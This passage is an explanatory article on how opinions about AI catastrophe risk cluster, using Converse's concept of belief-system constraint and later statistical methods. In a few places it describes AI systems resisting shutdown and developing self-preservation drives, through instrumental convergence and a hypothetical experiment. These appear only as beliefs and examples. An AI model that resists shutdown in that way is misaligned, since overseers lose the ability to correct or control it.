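# Belief-system constraint and the bundling of opinions on AI risk

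## What is a belief system, and what does constraint mean?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Expert estimates of this risk, informally called p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner; about 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano; and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both written about the danger for years.

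People who expect a catastrophe from AI also tend to think that very capable systems could arrive soon, that these systems will develop goals of their own, that people may be unable to switch them off, and that safety work is urgent. People who dismiss the danger tend to reject most of these claims. This pattern is a little odd because the questions look separate. For example, someone could think that dangerous systems are a century away, or that powerful systems will arrive soon and follow instructions.

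Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements on these matters to 111 AI experts. Their answers formed two clusters, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* also describes two polarised camps, but it takes them from Field, so it is not independent evidence.

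Political scientists call this kind of bundling constraint. The term goes back to Philip Converse's essay *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which used American surveys from the 1950s to argue that opinions are more tightly connected among political elites than in the mass public. Elites here are people who think about a domain often and in detail, and the mass public is the general population. Whether AI researchers resemble Converse's elites when they think about catastrophe is a separate question, but his terms help to state it clearly.

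### Static and dynamic constraint

Converse avoided the word "ideology" because he thought writers had used it in too many ways. He instead used "belief system" to mean a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of mutual dependence. Constraint is the degree of that dependence, and it comes in two kinds.

Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other beliefs from one belief at a single moment. In Converse's example, an observer who knows only that an American opposes the expansion of Social Security, the state pension scheme, can guess that the person is a conservative who also opposes nationalised industry, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. Two beliefs about AI show static constraint if, for most researchers, knowing only that a researcher expects future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own helps the observer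 guess whether she also thinks that people can always turn off a misbehaving system.

Converse defined dynamic constraint as the probability that a change in one belief would psychologically require, from the believer's own point of view, some compensating change elsewhere. Suppose an experiment convinces the same researcher that an AI system worked to avoid being shut down. Dynamic constraint is strong if she now feels that she has to revise another belief, perhaps her view that AI systems are mere tools. It is weak if she accepts the result and keeps all her other beliefs.

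Static constraint does not imply dynamic constraint. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and on political elites. They found that even among respondents with high static constraint, a change in one attitude need not change related ones. A person may, for example, have picked up two opinions from the same teacher or newspaper without basing either on the other.

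### What a correlation measures

Researchers usually express static constraint as a correlation, which measures how closely the answers to two questions move together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1, you can predict one answer exactly from the other. At 0, knowing one answer doesn't help you predict the other. A negative value means that people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other.

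Suppose 100 researchers answer yes or no to two statements. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or exceeds human experts) is too far away to worry about. The second is that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI.

| | Risks overstated: yes | Risks overstated: no |
|---|---|---|
| AGI too far away: yes | 40 | 10 |
| AGI too far away: no | 10 | 40 |

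Half the group says yes to each statement, so an observer with no other information would guess an answer correctly about 50 times in 100. An observer who knows a person's first answer and guesses that the second will match would be right 80 times in 100. The correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatched cells, divided by a figure that depends on the row and column totals, here 50 × 50. That gives (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6. With 25 people in every cell, the correlation would be 0.

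Field drew a diagram of his respondents' beliefs, with a line between two statements wherever their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. In a group split evenly like the imaginary one, a correlation of 0.25 would raise the observer's score from 50 correct guesses to 62 or 63. (Field's respondents answered on a five-point scale, so the comparison is rough.) A line can therefore join two statements even when knowing someone's answer to one still leaves a good deal of guesswork about their answer to the other.

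A more basic limit is that a correlation describes a group, while Converse's definition concerns dependence among one person's beliefs. Converse granted that constraint is easy to measure only "as an average among individuals". Rapoport (1978) made the objection more forcefully, arguing that correlations show how consistent an electorate is as a whole, but not how people formed their attitudes or whether one attitude depends on another. Of the 40 imaginary researchers who said yes to both statements, some may have reasoned from the first to the second and others may have picked up both from colleagues, but the correlation would be 0.6 in either case.

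### Centrality, range and cruxes

When a change in one belief does force a change elsewhere, there is usually more than one way to restore the balance. Converse's illustration was a voter who strongly favours a policy, likes a political party, and knows that the party supports the policy. The party then reverses its stand. Once the voter can no longer deny the news, he can cool towards the party or change his mind about the policy. Whichever belief gives way is the less central one. Centrality, for Converse, is a belief's resistance to change when it conflicts with another. (Later studies of belief networks use the same word for how far a belief connects the rest.)

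The example works only if the voter knew where the party stood. If he had never known, the party's reversal would put no pressure on him, because the two attitudes would not have been part of one system. Centrality can also shift over a lifetime. People normally value ends above means, but a miser has come to value money as an end.

The researcher who learned that a system had worked to avoid shutdown faces a choice like the voter's. She can give up the idea that AI systems are tools, or she can keep it and decide that the system had an ordinary bug that better training will remove. If she keeps it and adjusts a smaller belief instead, the tool view is the more central of the two. Converse thought that central beliefs are so stable because people can adjust the many peripheral beliefs around them instead.

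A crux is a belief that would change a person's overall view of AI risk if it changed. One researcher might stop worrying if someone convinced her that people could reliably switch off any AI system. A colleague who fears what governments will do with obedient machines could accept the same point and worry just as much, so it is a crux only for her. People can confuse cruxes with central beliefs, which are beliefs that are hard to change. A belief can be both, and disagreements about it are then hard to resolve. Some people have several cruxes, while others have many considerations, none of which would change their overall view on its own. Correlations between beliefs cannot show which ones are cruxes, because that depends on what would happen if a belief changed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and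 domain experts who disagreed about the danger, to study where such disagreement comes from.

Belief systems also differ in range, the variety of things they cover. Converse's narrow examples were doctrines about the proper way to baptise and theories about how the weather affects health. His example at the other extreme was a system that joined control of the means of production, the social role of religion and a doctrine of aesthetics. Field's results hint at where the range of opinion on AI risk might stop. Views on how fast to build AGI correlated with views on danger and control. The belief that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration for their own sake barely correlated with the others, although one might expect people who see AI as an agent to favour it.

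### Knowing what goes with what, and knowing why

Converse distinguished between knowing which ideas in a belief system go together and the harder matter of knowing why. People can know that ideas go together without knowing why, but the reverse is rare. He guessed, without reporting a measurement, that most Americans of the time had absorbed the notion that communists are atheists, but that probably no more than a quarter had even tried to explain the connection. Knowledge of which ideas go together spreads more easily, so many people can adopt a matching set of opinions while few could reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

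Some people lack even the first level. One man in Converse's interviews called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich and he was a working man. When asked, he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists believe. His belief system was tightly constrained, but it contained little beyond the two classes and the two political camps.

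Something similar may happen with opinions on AI. Instrumental convergence is the argument that a capable agent will pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever its final goal, because an agent that has been shut down achieves nothing. It is the standard reason for expecting advanced systems to resist being switched off. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of the term, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them accepted the conclusion despite having at most heard of the term. This is only suggestive, since a respondent might know the reasoning without its label or have worked it out alone.

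Converse named logical, psychological and social sources of constraint. Logic rules out some combinations of opinions, such as wanting higher public spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. The psychological source is a broad outlook on people and society that ties together many narrower opinions. The social source is that people in similar positions share interests and information, and that opinions reach them in ready-made packages. Converse ranked logic as the weakest source and social life as the strongest.

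### Who is the elite on AI risk?

Converse's claim was about elites, so applying it to AI requires deciding who counts as the elite. It could be machine-learning researchers as a whole, the smaller group who specialise in safety, or the few prominent people whose estimates are often quoted.

Machine-learning researchers know far more about the technology than the public does. But Converse distinguished his elites by how much more often they "think about" the elements of politics than other people do, not by general cleverness or schooling alone. He held that this thinking both joins more ideas into one system and removes contradictions. He added that specialised interests strongly modify the effect of education, since one person follows politics, another religion and another fishing. A machine-learning researcher may likewise be interested in compressing images and seldom think about AI risk.

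In October 2023, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). (Grace ran another round in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.) They asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. 1,113 said a lot or a great deal, while 621, more than a fifth of the sample, said little or very little.

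The two groups seem to differ on the danger, but it is unclear by how much. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. If 71% of a group are above 10%, its median must be too, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The medians on separate questions about human extinction, 9% and 5%, are probably safer to compare. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think about the subject a great deal because it already worries them.

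The same problem applies to safety specialists as a choice of elite. They know the arguments best, but many of them presumably took up the work because they found the arguments convincing. Field's survey included no more than about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. They almost unanimously rejected the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while academics averaged 2.93. Correlations depend on differences between people's answers, so a group that agrees this closely could show hardly any static constraint even if its members' beliefs were tightly connected.

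Converse thought that only a tiny share of any population combines ideas into packages that others find convincing, and that everyone else receives those packages. Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky may well create such packages for AI risk, but a handful of famous people is far too few for statistical analysis. Converse also warned that people who comment publicly on politics talk mostly with one another, and so come to assume that the wider public shares their understanding of how ideas connect. People who debate AI risk in public could easily make the same mistake about the rest of their field.

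Converse's own criterion is how often a person thinks about the domain, so people with the same job title can fall into different groups. By that standard, a professor with twenty years of publications who rarely considers catastrophe belongs with the mass public on this subject, while a sceptic who argues about it every week belongs with the elite.

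## Do political elites really hold more tightly linked opinions than the public?

In 1960 interviewers asked Americans whether one party was more conservative than the other, and what they meant by the word. By Converse's count, about 17% understood much of what separates liberals from conservatives and 37% had no clear idea. Many of the others thought the difference was mainly about spending or saving money. These answers may only measure vocabulary, since people might hold an orderly set of opinions without being able to describe the order. If so, their answers on particular policies should still be correlated, and Converse checked whether they were.

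### The 1958 comparison

Converse compared 1958 candidates for Congress with a national sample of the electorate from the same year. Both groups gave their party preference and answered questions on four domestic issues (employment, federal aid to education, federal housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military aid, and isolationism). The questions were similar but not identical. On military matters, for example, interviewers asked the public about keeping American soldiers abroad.

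For each pair of items, Converse calculated tau-gamma, a coefficient from the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal that has the same scale as a correlation. He chose it because it also responds to one-way links. If everyone who wants federal housing also wants aid to education, but many people want aid to education without federal housing, an ordinary correlation would understate how orderly that pattern is. He then averaged the coefficients, ignoring their signs.

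| Average coefficient | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Within domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Within foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on domestic and foreign issues were slightly more closely linked (an average coefficient of 0.25) than the public's views on different domestic issues (0.23). The groups differed even more on party preference, which had a coefficient of 0.68 with both employment and housing among candidates but no more than 0.20 with any issue among the public. The public sample included graduates and political enthusiasts in their normal proportions, so the opinions of the rest of the public were probably even less closely linked than these averages suggest.

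Converse ignored the signs of the coefficients, so a second difference doesn't show in his averages. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active American role abroad (0.35), but among the public the same two opinions were slightly negatively correlated (−0.17). With signs included, the twelve coefficients between domestic and foreign issues average 0.24 for the candidates and only about 0.02 for the public. So the public's opinions were more loosely linked, and the links that existed often didn't match the ones that politicians took for granted.

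Converse expected the same contrast with other elites and other issues. He thought it would appear if newspaper editors or political writers replaced the candidates, and also outside politics, for instance between clergy and church members on questions of religious controversy. He gave no figures for the clergy. Anyone who applies his finding to AI researchers is relying more on this prediction than on the 1958 data.

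He also predicted an exception for questions that plainly concern a visible social group. People with little political information can answer all of these from their feelings about the group, so their answers should correlate. His survey had one such pair, on school desegregation and on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. The coefficient among the public was 0.57, higher than for any pair in the main comparison. Among candidates it was only 0.31 for a roughly similar pair. However, the candidates' question on schools mentioned federal aid, and some of them objected to federal aid of any kind. Converse removed the 7% who had clearly misread the question's intention, but a single pair with different wording is weak evidence for a general rule.

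### Could noisy answers explain the gap?

People sometimes misread a survey question, tick the wrong box or hesitate between two options that both roughly fit. These random errors make two opinions look less closely related than they are. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that vague survey questions could produce much of the instability that Converse had seen in the public's opinions. The same objection applies to Converse's coefficients.

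The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. The standard formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first item × reliability of the second item)

Suppose that two opinions have a true correlation of 0.50 and that each question has a reliability of 0.45. The square root of 0.45 × 0.45 is 0.45, and 0.50 × 0.45 is about 0.23. This happens to be the public's average on domestic issues, so noise on this scale could hide a level of constraint close to the candidates' 0.53. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and Converse used a different coefficient, so this is only a guide.)

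A reliability of 0.45 is plausible on one reading of the evidence. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. On average, answers to a single economic question correlated at about 0.45 between interviews. If every shift was an error rather than a real change of mind, that figure would be the reliability. Other methods give a higher reliability. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* puts random error at only 23% of the variation in answers to issue questions. With reliabilities near 0.77, an observed correlation of 0.23 would imply a true correlation of about 0.30, and most of the gap would remain.

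The candidates' answers must have contained some noise too, and correcting for it would raise their figures. Noise can't account for the differences in sign, because random error moves a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad subject so that a person's random errors would partly cancel out. They concluded that most of the public holds stable opinions on such subjects. The gap between people with high and low general political knowledge was modest, about 0.15 in the correlation between interviews. If the instability came from people who knew little about politics, one would expect a larger gap.

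Averaging raises the public's apparent constraint. In the panels that Freeder and colleagues used, averaging four questions instead of using one raised the average correlation between interviews from 0.45 to 0.62. If 0.62 is the reliability of the averaged answers, then by the formula the same true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.31 instead of 0.23. Studies that correlate single questions, as Converse did, therefore tend to make the public look less constrained than it is.

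However, averaging makes some voters look moderate when they hold extreme views from both the left and the right. Hare, Highton and Jones (2021), in *The Space of American Public Opinion*, give the example of people who want to ban all sales of firearms and also end all government spending on health care.

### What counts as an error?

Averaging removes random variation whatever its source, and bad questions are only one source. Freeder and colleagues wrote this out as a small model:

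answer = true attitude + u + v + p × w

u is measurement error, and v is variation in the considerations that come to mind during the interview. The last term, w, is the extra randomness in the answers of people who don't know where the parties stand on the issue, and p is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. A longer list of questions can shrink u, v and w, so you can't tell from the improvement how much of the noise came from the survey. If someone makes up an opinion on the spot and a different one two years later, she may appear, after a statistical correction, to have a settled view that she never had.

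Comparing elites with the public is one way to separate the two explanations. When researchers ask both groups identical questions, elites give much more stable answers, according to work by Converse and Roy Pierce (1986) and Kent Jennings (1992) that Freeder and colleagues cite. If the wording was at fault, it should have confused the elites too. A question about "guaranteed jobs" could be vague to a plumber and clear to a legislator who has debated it for years, but even then the legislator has a more definite opinion about the policy.

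For a sharper test within the public, Freeder and colleagues sorted people by whether they knew which side each party or candidate took on the issue being studied. Earlier studies had mostly sorted people by general political knowledge, such as how many factual questions about politics they could answer. Freeder and colleagues counted respondents as knowing the sides only if they placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews, which reduced the effect of lucky guesses.

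In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, respondents gave their views twice on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Among those who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between their average positions in the two interviews was 0.88. Among those who got none right, it was 0.36. The difference by political knowledge was smaller, with a correlation of 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of the sample and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. Across all the American and British panels with four questions, the correlation averaged 0.82 for people who knew every placement and 0.34 for people who knew none.

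Averaging over more questions hardly increased the stability of measured opinions among people who knew none of the parties' positions. This counts against the measurement-error account, because averaging should have revealed stable opinions if these people had them. Freeder and colleagues also found that the same respondent tended to give more stable answers on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she did not. That rules out explanations based on differences between people, such as some paying more attention to surveys.

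On most issues, even people who knew where their party stood had unstable opinions if they disagreed with it. The exceptions were a few subjects that people can judge without much information, such as abortion and marijuana. Freeder and colleagues think the overall pattern fits best with voters adopting their party's positions, although they grant that some voters choose a party because they already care about an issue. They estimate that about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given issue.

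This range measures how stable single opinions are over time, although Coppock and Green cite it as the share of Americans whose opinions show static constraint. Stability and constraint are related, since an answer that changes at random can't reliably predict a person's other opinions. But someone could hold stable opinions that are unrelated to one another.

### People who organise their opinions differently

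The political scientist Robert Lane objected to the whole approach. After long conversations with a small group of working men, he thought that people connect their opinions in personal ways that a large survey can miss. A man's belief that charity begins with one's own family might lead him to oppose welfare and foreign aid but support a generous state pension, a combination that looks inconsistent on a liberal-conservative scale.

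Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg put this objection in statistical terms in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics* (2014). They grouped American respondents by how their opinions on different issues were related, rather than by the opinions themselves. One group followed the familiar liberal-conservative pattern, and another had only weak links between issues. A third group separated economics from morality, so that people who were conservative on one were often liberal on the other.

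A correlation over the whole sample can hide groups that link their opinions in different ways. If economic and moral opinions correlate at +0.5 in one half of the population and at −0.5 in the other, and the two halves are otherwise alike, the correlation for everyone together is 0, even though the opinions are linked in both halves. A low correlation can therefore mean either that each person's beliefs are loosely linked or that people disagree about which beliefs go together.

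Feldman (2013) likewise found that people differ considerably in how their ideologies are structured, and that a single left-right scale obscures this. Work by the psychologist Mark Brandt, which he discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How We Connect Our Political Beliefs*, indicates that beliefs that go together across a society do not necessarily go together in the same way within one person.

This objection mainly changes how to interpret Converse's result. The candidates' coefficients were still higher than the public's, but some of the gap may arise because candidates agree with one another about which opinions belong together, rather than because each candidate's own opinions are more tightly linked. Converse's table can't separate these explanations, and methods that measure links between many beliefs at once face the same problem.

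### Later elites

In most later comparisons, researchers ask how many dimensions they need to describe people's opinions. One dimension is enough if a person's left-right position predicts her views on taxes, abortion and defence fairly well. If her views on taxes reveal little about her views on abortion, researchers need at least two.

In Congress, one dimension accounts for most voting, but votes are an imperfect guide to members' beliefs because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote and press members to vote together. Lupton (2015), in *A Comparison of the Structure of Elite and Mass Political Attitudes*, therefore used surveys of delegates to the Democratic and Republican national conventions from 1980 to 2004. The delegates' attitudes fitted a single liberal-conservative dimension, and so did their views on almost every item in the federal budget. Only a small percentage of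 ordinary citizens had attitudes organised in much the same way, and they were the most politically sophisticated, by a measure that combined interest, involvement and knowledge.

Lupton, Myers and Thornton, in *Political Sophistication and the Dimensionality of Elite and Mass Political Attitudes, 1980-2004*, took up a related dispute over whether more complex political thinking aligns attitudes along one dimension or spreads them over several. Hare and colleagues cite their work as evidence that one dimension describes elites' attitudes well but that describing the public's takes more than one. They cite Jennings as evidence that party activists' attitudes are similarly ordered.

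Hare and colleagues themselves reach a more favourable conclusion about the public. They measured how often each pair of respondents disagreed on policy and mapped them so that people who disagreed more often were further apart. The map needed only a few dimensions to represent these disagreements. This structure was clearest among politically sophisticated voters, but it was also present among the others. Economic and social opinions now overlap so much that a single dimension often predicts presidential votes about as well as several.

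Nearly all the elites in these studies are candidates, delegates, activists or donors. People reach such positions partly by being loyal to a party, and then spend their time among other loyalists. Some of their constraint may therefore come from how parties recruit and reward people rather than from thinking hard about politics. Newspaper editors and other elites whom Converse mentioned but didn't measure would be a better test of whether thinking about a subject is enough to produce constraint.

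### Has the public become more constrained?

American politicians have moved much further apart since 1958, and voters can now see more easily which opinions belong to which party. Coppock and Green conclude from the research that constraint in the public is probably stronger now than in Converse's day. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, one of the studies behind this view, used panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a statistical model that separates people's preferences from measurement error. Preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods, and ideological thinking increased over time at every level of political sophistication.

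Other researchers dispute how far the change has spread. Jewitt and Goren found increases only among the most interested and active citizens. Lupton found that polarisation among elites had done little to organise most people's opinions, but his data end in 2004. According to Grossmann's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski more recently found that Americans' positions on economic, social, racial and foreign issues have become more closely aligned with each other and with their party.

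Kalmoe (2020) is much more sceptical. On several measures, he finds that less than a third of the public thinks and acts ideologically, and that few people have well-organised views on policy. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ideological. A voter who adopts her party's position on ten issues without knowing why they go together will show strong static constraint, but Kalmoe's stricter measures would exclude her.

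Some evidence also suggests that attitudes do not simply become more stable as people become better informed. A study that Michigan State University publicised in 2023 found that political interest and education had no significant effect on how stable people's attitudes were, whereas how strongly they identified with an ideology did. This fits Freeder and colleagues' finding that general knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing which side takes which position.

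Despite all of this, the contrast between elites and the public still holds, though its size is much less certain. Coppock and Green still describe ordinary voters' opinions in different policy areas as weakly correlated, both in absolute terms and compared with elites'. Converse's figures of 0.53 for elites and 0.23 for the public are not adjusted for noise, and nobody can say exactly how much noise to remove without first deciding whether an unstable answer reflects bad measurement or a weak opinion.

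The claim that the public has almost no organised opinions has held up less well. The most politically sophisticated citizens resemble convention delegates in how closely their opinions are linked, and some other citizens organise their opinions in ways that a left-right scale doesn't capture. These findings also come mainly from the United States, where two parties have spent decades teaching voters which opinions go together. Coppock and Green note that constraint among the public may be higher in other countries.

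## How is the tightness of a set of beliefs measured?

Tightness is the strength of the links between beliefs. Converse summarised it by averaging correlation coefficients. Most later measures also start from a table of correlations, but they differ in what they calculate from it. The differences are easiest to see in a small invented table.

Suppose a large group of researchers rate four statements. Statement D is that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The other three are premises people often give for D: very capable systems will arrive soon (A), they will pursue goals of their own (B), and people will be unable to switch them off (C). The ratings correlate as follows.

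| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: capable systems soon | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B: goals of their own | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C: no way to switch them off | | | 0.50 |

### Averages and factors

The simplest measure is the mean absolute correlation. The six figures add up to 2.66, so the mean is 0.44. Ignoring the signs means the result doesn't depend on which way a question is worded. If the survey had asked whether people will be *able* to switch the systems off, the correlations with C would be negative, but the beliefs would be just as tightly linked.

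Another measure is how well a single score can stand in for all the answers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. Here the best weights are roughly 1.0 for A and B, 0.9 for C and 1.2 for D, and the resulting score accounts for 59% of the variation in the four answers. Researchers often call this the share of variance on the first factor, although factor analysis is a slightly different technique. With four answers, the share can range from 25% if they are unrelated to 100% if they are identical. With forty answers the minimum is 2.5%, so shares from surveys with different numbers of questions are hard to compare.

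Neither figure shows which beliefs are linked. If the three premises correlated at 0.88 with one another and not at all with D, the mean would still be 0.44, and the first factor's share would rise to 69%. These researchers' premises would be very tightly linked to one another but uncorrelated with how worried they were.

### Belief network analysis

A belief network is a graph whose nodes are survey items and whose edges are the statistical links between them, so it keeps information that an average loses. In *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, Boutyline (2017) presents belief network analysis, which he developed with Stephen Vaisey to find the central belief in such a network.

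One candidate is the belief with the highest total constraint, which is the sum of its absolute correlations with all the others. D has 1.70, A and B have 1.26 each, and C has 1.10. But a belief's total also rises when the survey includes near-duplicates of it. Suppose the survey includes two rewordings of A, each of which correlates at 0.9 with A and is related to the other statements only through A. A's total rises to 3.06 and D's only to 2.78. A now has the highest total, although most of it comes from other questions about timing.

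Boutyline and Vaisey therefore look for the belief that connects the others. They give every link a length of 1/r², where r is the correlation, so that stronger links are shorter. The links from A to D and from B to D each have a length of 1/0.36, or 2.8. C to D is 4.0, A to B is 7.7, and A to C and B to C are 11.1 each. They then find the shortest path between each pair of beliefs. The direct path from A to B is 7.7 long, but the path through D is only 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6. From A or B to C, the path through D is 6.8 long, compared with 11.1 for the direct path.

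A belief's betweenness is the share of pairs of other beliefs whose shortest path runs through it. D lies on all three paths between premises, so its betweenness is 1, and each premise's is 0. When the two rewordings of A are included, D lies on seven of ten paths and A on none, even though A is more correlated with the other beliefs than D is.

Centralization, which describes the whole network, is the sum of the differences in betweenness between the most central belief and each of the others, divided by the largest sum possible in a network of that size. It is 1 in the original example, where a single belief lies on every path, and would be 0 if all beliefs were equally central.

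These results depend on the definition of length. If length were 1/r instead of 1/r², the direct link from A to B would have a length of 2.8 and the path through D a length of 3.3. Every premise would then connect directly to the others, and D's betweenness would fall from 1 to 0.

Boutyline and Vaisey justify their version with a model of how beliefs form. A person starts with one central belief, derives a few broad opinions from it, and derives narrower opinions from those, with a random error at each step. In one example, the central belief produces two broad opinions, each of which produces three narrow ones. The central belief no longer has the highest total constraint once the variance of each error reaches about 0.98 times the variance of the central belief. However, the errors also weaken the direct links between opinions on different branches. Boutyline and Vaisey prove that whenever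 the shortest path between two such opinions is indirect, it passes through the central belief or through a belief that correlates with it at 0.74 or more. If people form their beliefs in some other way, betweenness still describes the network, but the most central belief may not be the source of the others.

### What the method found in American opinion

Boutyline and Vaisey used the method to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that people understand government by analogy with the family. In his view, conservatives apply a strict model of parenting to politics and liberals apply a nurturing one. An earlier study had supported the theory by showing that parenting values predicted many policy opinions in an American survey from the 2000 election.

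The analysis used 46 items from the same survey, answered by 1,543 respondents, and merged some closely related items to leave 40 variables. Ideological identity, or where people place themselves between liberal and conservative, had a betweenness of 0.35. Support for limited government came next with 0.12. The three parenting questions together lay on only 7% of the shortest paths, so parenting values could predict other opinions while doing little to connect them.

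To check that the result was not due to chance in sampling, the researchers randomly resampled the respondents 1,000 times, and ideological identity was the most central belief every time. It also remained the most central in random selections of 28 beliefs that included it. When they left it out, no other belief was consistently the most central.

They then divided the respondents in 16 ways, by characteristics such as income, religion, age and knowledge of politics, into 44 overlapping subgroups. Centralization ranged from 0.10 to 0.48. Respondents who knew a lot about politics had a mean absolute correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the whole sample. But in comparisons of groups such as men and women, typically 98.7% of the correlations that were statistically significant in both groups had the same sign. The lowest figure was 87.4%, between people with high and low political knowledge.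 Only 11 of the 44 networks had a statistically reliable centre, and in all 11 it was ideological identity.

Boutyline and Vaisey conclude that American groups differ in how organised their political beliefs are, but not in the logic that organises them. This conflicts with Baldassarri and Goldberg's finding that one group of Americans separated economics from morality. Boutyline and Vaisey re-examined the published results for this group and found that only 3 of the 48 average correlations between different policy areas were negative. Most of the rest were weaker versions of the usual liberal-conservative links, or too weak to distinguish from zero.

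A demographic group might contain people with opposite patterns of belief, which would cancel out in the group's correlations. The study therefore also used mutual information, which can detect a relationship even when opposite patterns bring the correlation to zero. Across pairs of beliefs, mutual information correlated at 0.91 with the squared correlations, so there was little sign of such cancelling. This is fairly good evidence that Americans' political beliefs in 2000 followed one shared logic. It doesn't show that ideological identity produced the other opinions, and the study acknowledges that its data cannot rule out that people first acquire their opinions and then choose a label that fits.

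### Removing indirect links

A and B correlate at 0.36 in the example, but perhaps only because both correlate with D. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two items when the other items are held fixed. *SimPol* (2026), a study of belief networks in 23 European countries, distinguishes networks of ordinary correlations, which show whether two beliefs vary together across people, from networks of partial correlations, which show whether they remain associated after controlling for all the other beliefs in the model.

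With one item held fixed, the formula is:

partial r of A and B given D = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²) × (1 − r_BD²))

The numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6, which is zero. For A and C, and for B and C, it is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is also zero. Among researchers who are equally worried overall, knowing what someone thinks about timing doesn't help you predict what she thinks about machines having goals. The partial-correlation network therefore has only three edges, which join D to A (0.48), B (0.48) and C (0.37). These values are lower than the ordinary correlations because each one leaves out what the other premises also explain.

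In real samples, partial correlations are almost never exactly zero, so researchers commonly use the graphical lasso, which shrinks weak links and sets many to zero. This makes the network sparse enough to read.

Holding an item fixed can also create a link. Suppose that A and B are unrelated across researchers, but each correlates at 0.6 with D because researchers consider both when they judge the danger. The partial correlation between A and B, holding D fixed, is (0 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.56. Among equally worried researchers, those who reject one reason for worrying will usually accept the other. The network would show a strong negative link between two premises that researchers hold independently.

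### Does the overall view cause the others?

In the original example, D has the highest total constraint, lies on every shortest path, and accounts for all the links between the premises. Several different histories would produce this table, including one in which researchers first become worried and then accept whatever premises support the worry.

A researcher might decide that capable systems are coming soon, become worried as a result, and accept B and C because she is worried. Or a hidden outlook, such as a general distrust of new technology, might shape all four answers, and D might happen to measure that outlook almost perfectly.

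Researchers might even reason from the premises to the conclusion. With all answers on a standard scale, suppose each person's overall worry (D) is 0.38 × A + 0.38 × B + 0.27 × C plus a random remainder. If A and B already correlate at 0.36, and each correlates with C at 0.30, perhaps because the same people read the same books, then the correlations of A, B and C with D are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. This version does need a coincidence, since nothing in it forces the correlation between A and B to equal 0.6 × 0.6. But real data would match only approximately, which is weak evidence against this version.

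The same ambiguity arises with more complicated networks. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) distinguishes three views of what a set of answers has in common: a hidden variable causes the answers, the answers together make up the hidden variable, or the answers affect one another. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that a standard network model for yes-or-no answers is mathematically equivalent to certain models with hidden variables. According to *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026), network models can recover meaningful structure even when a common cause generated the data. A network that fits the answers well is therefore not evidence that the beliefs in it influence one another.

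### The Causal Attitude Network model

Some psychologists make that influence an explicit assumption. In the Causal Attitude Network model, which Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, introduced, an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that push one another towards consistency. The model borrows its mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. Each reaction x is +1 if a person endorses it and −1 if she doesn't, and every combination of reactions has an energy:

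energy = − Σ τᵢxᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

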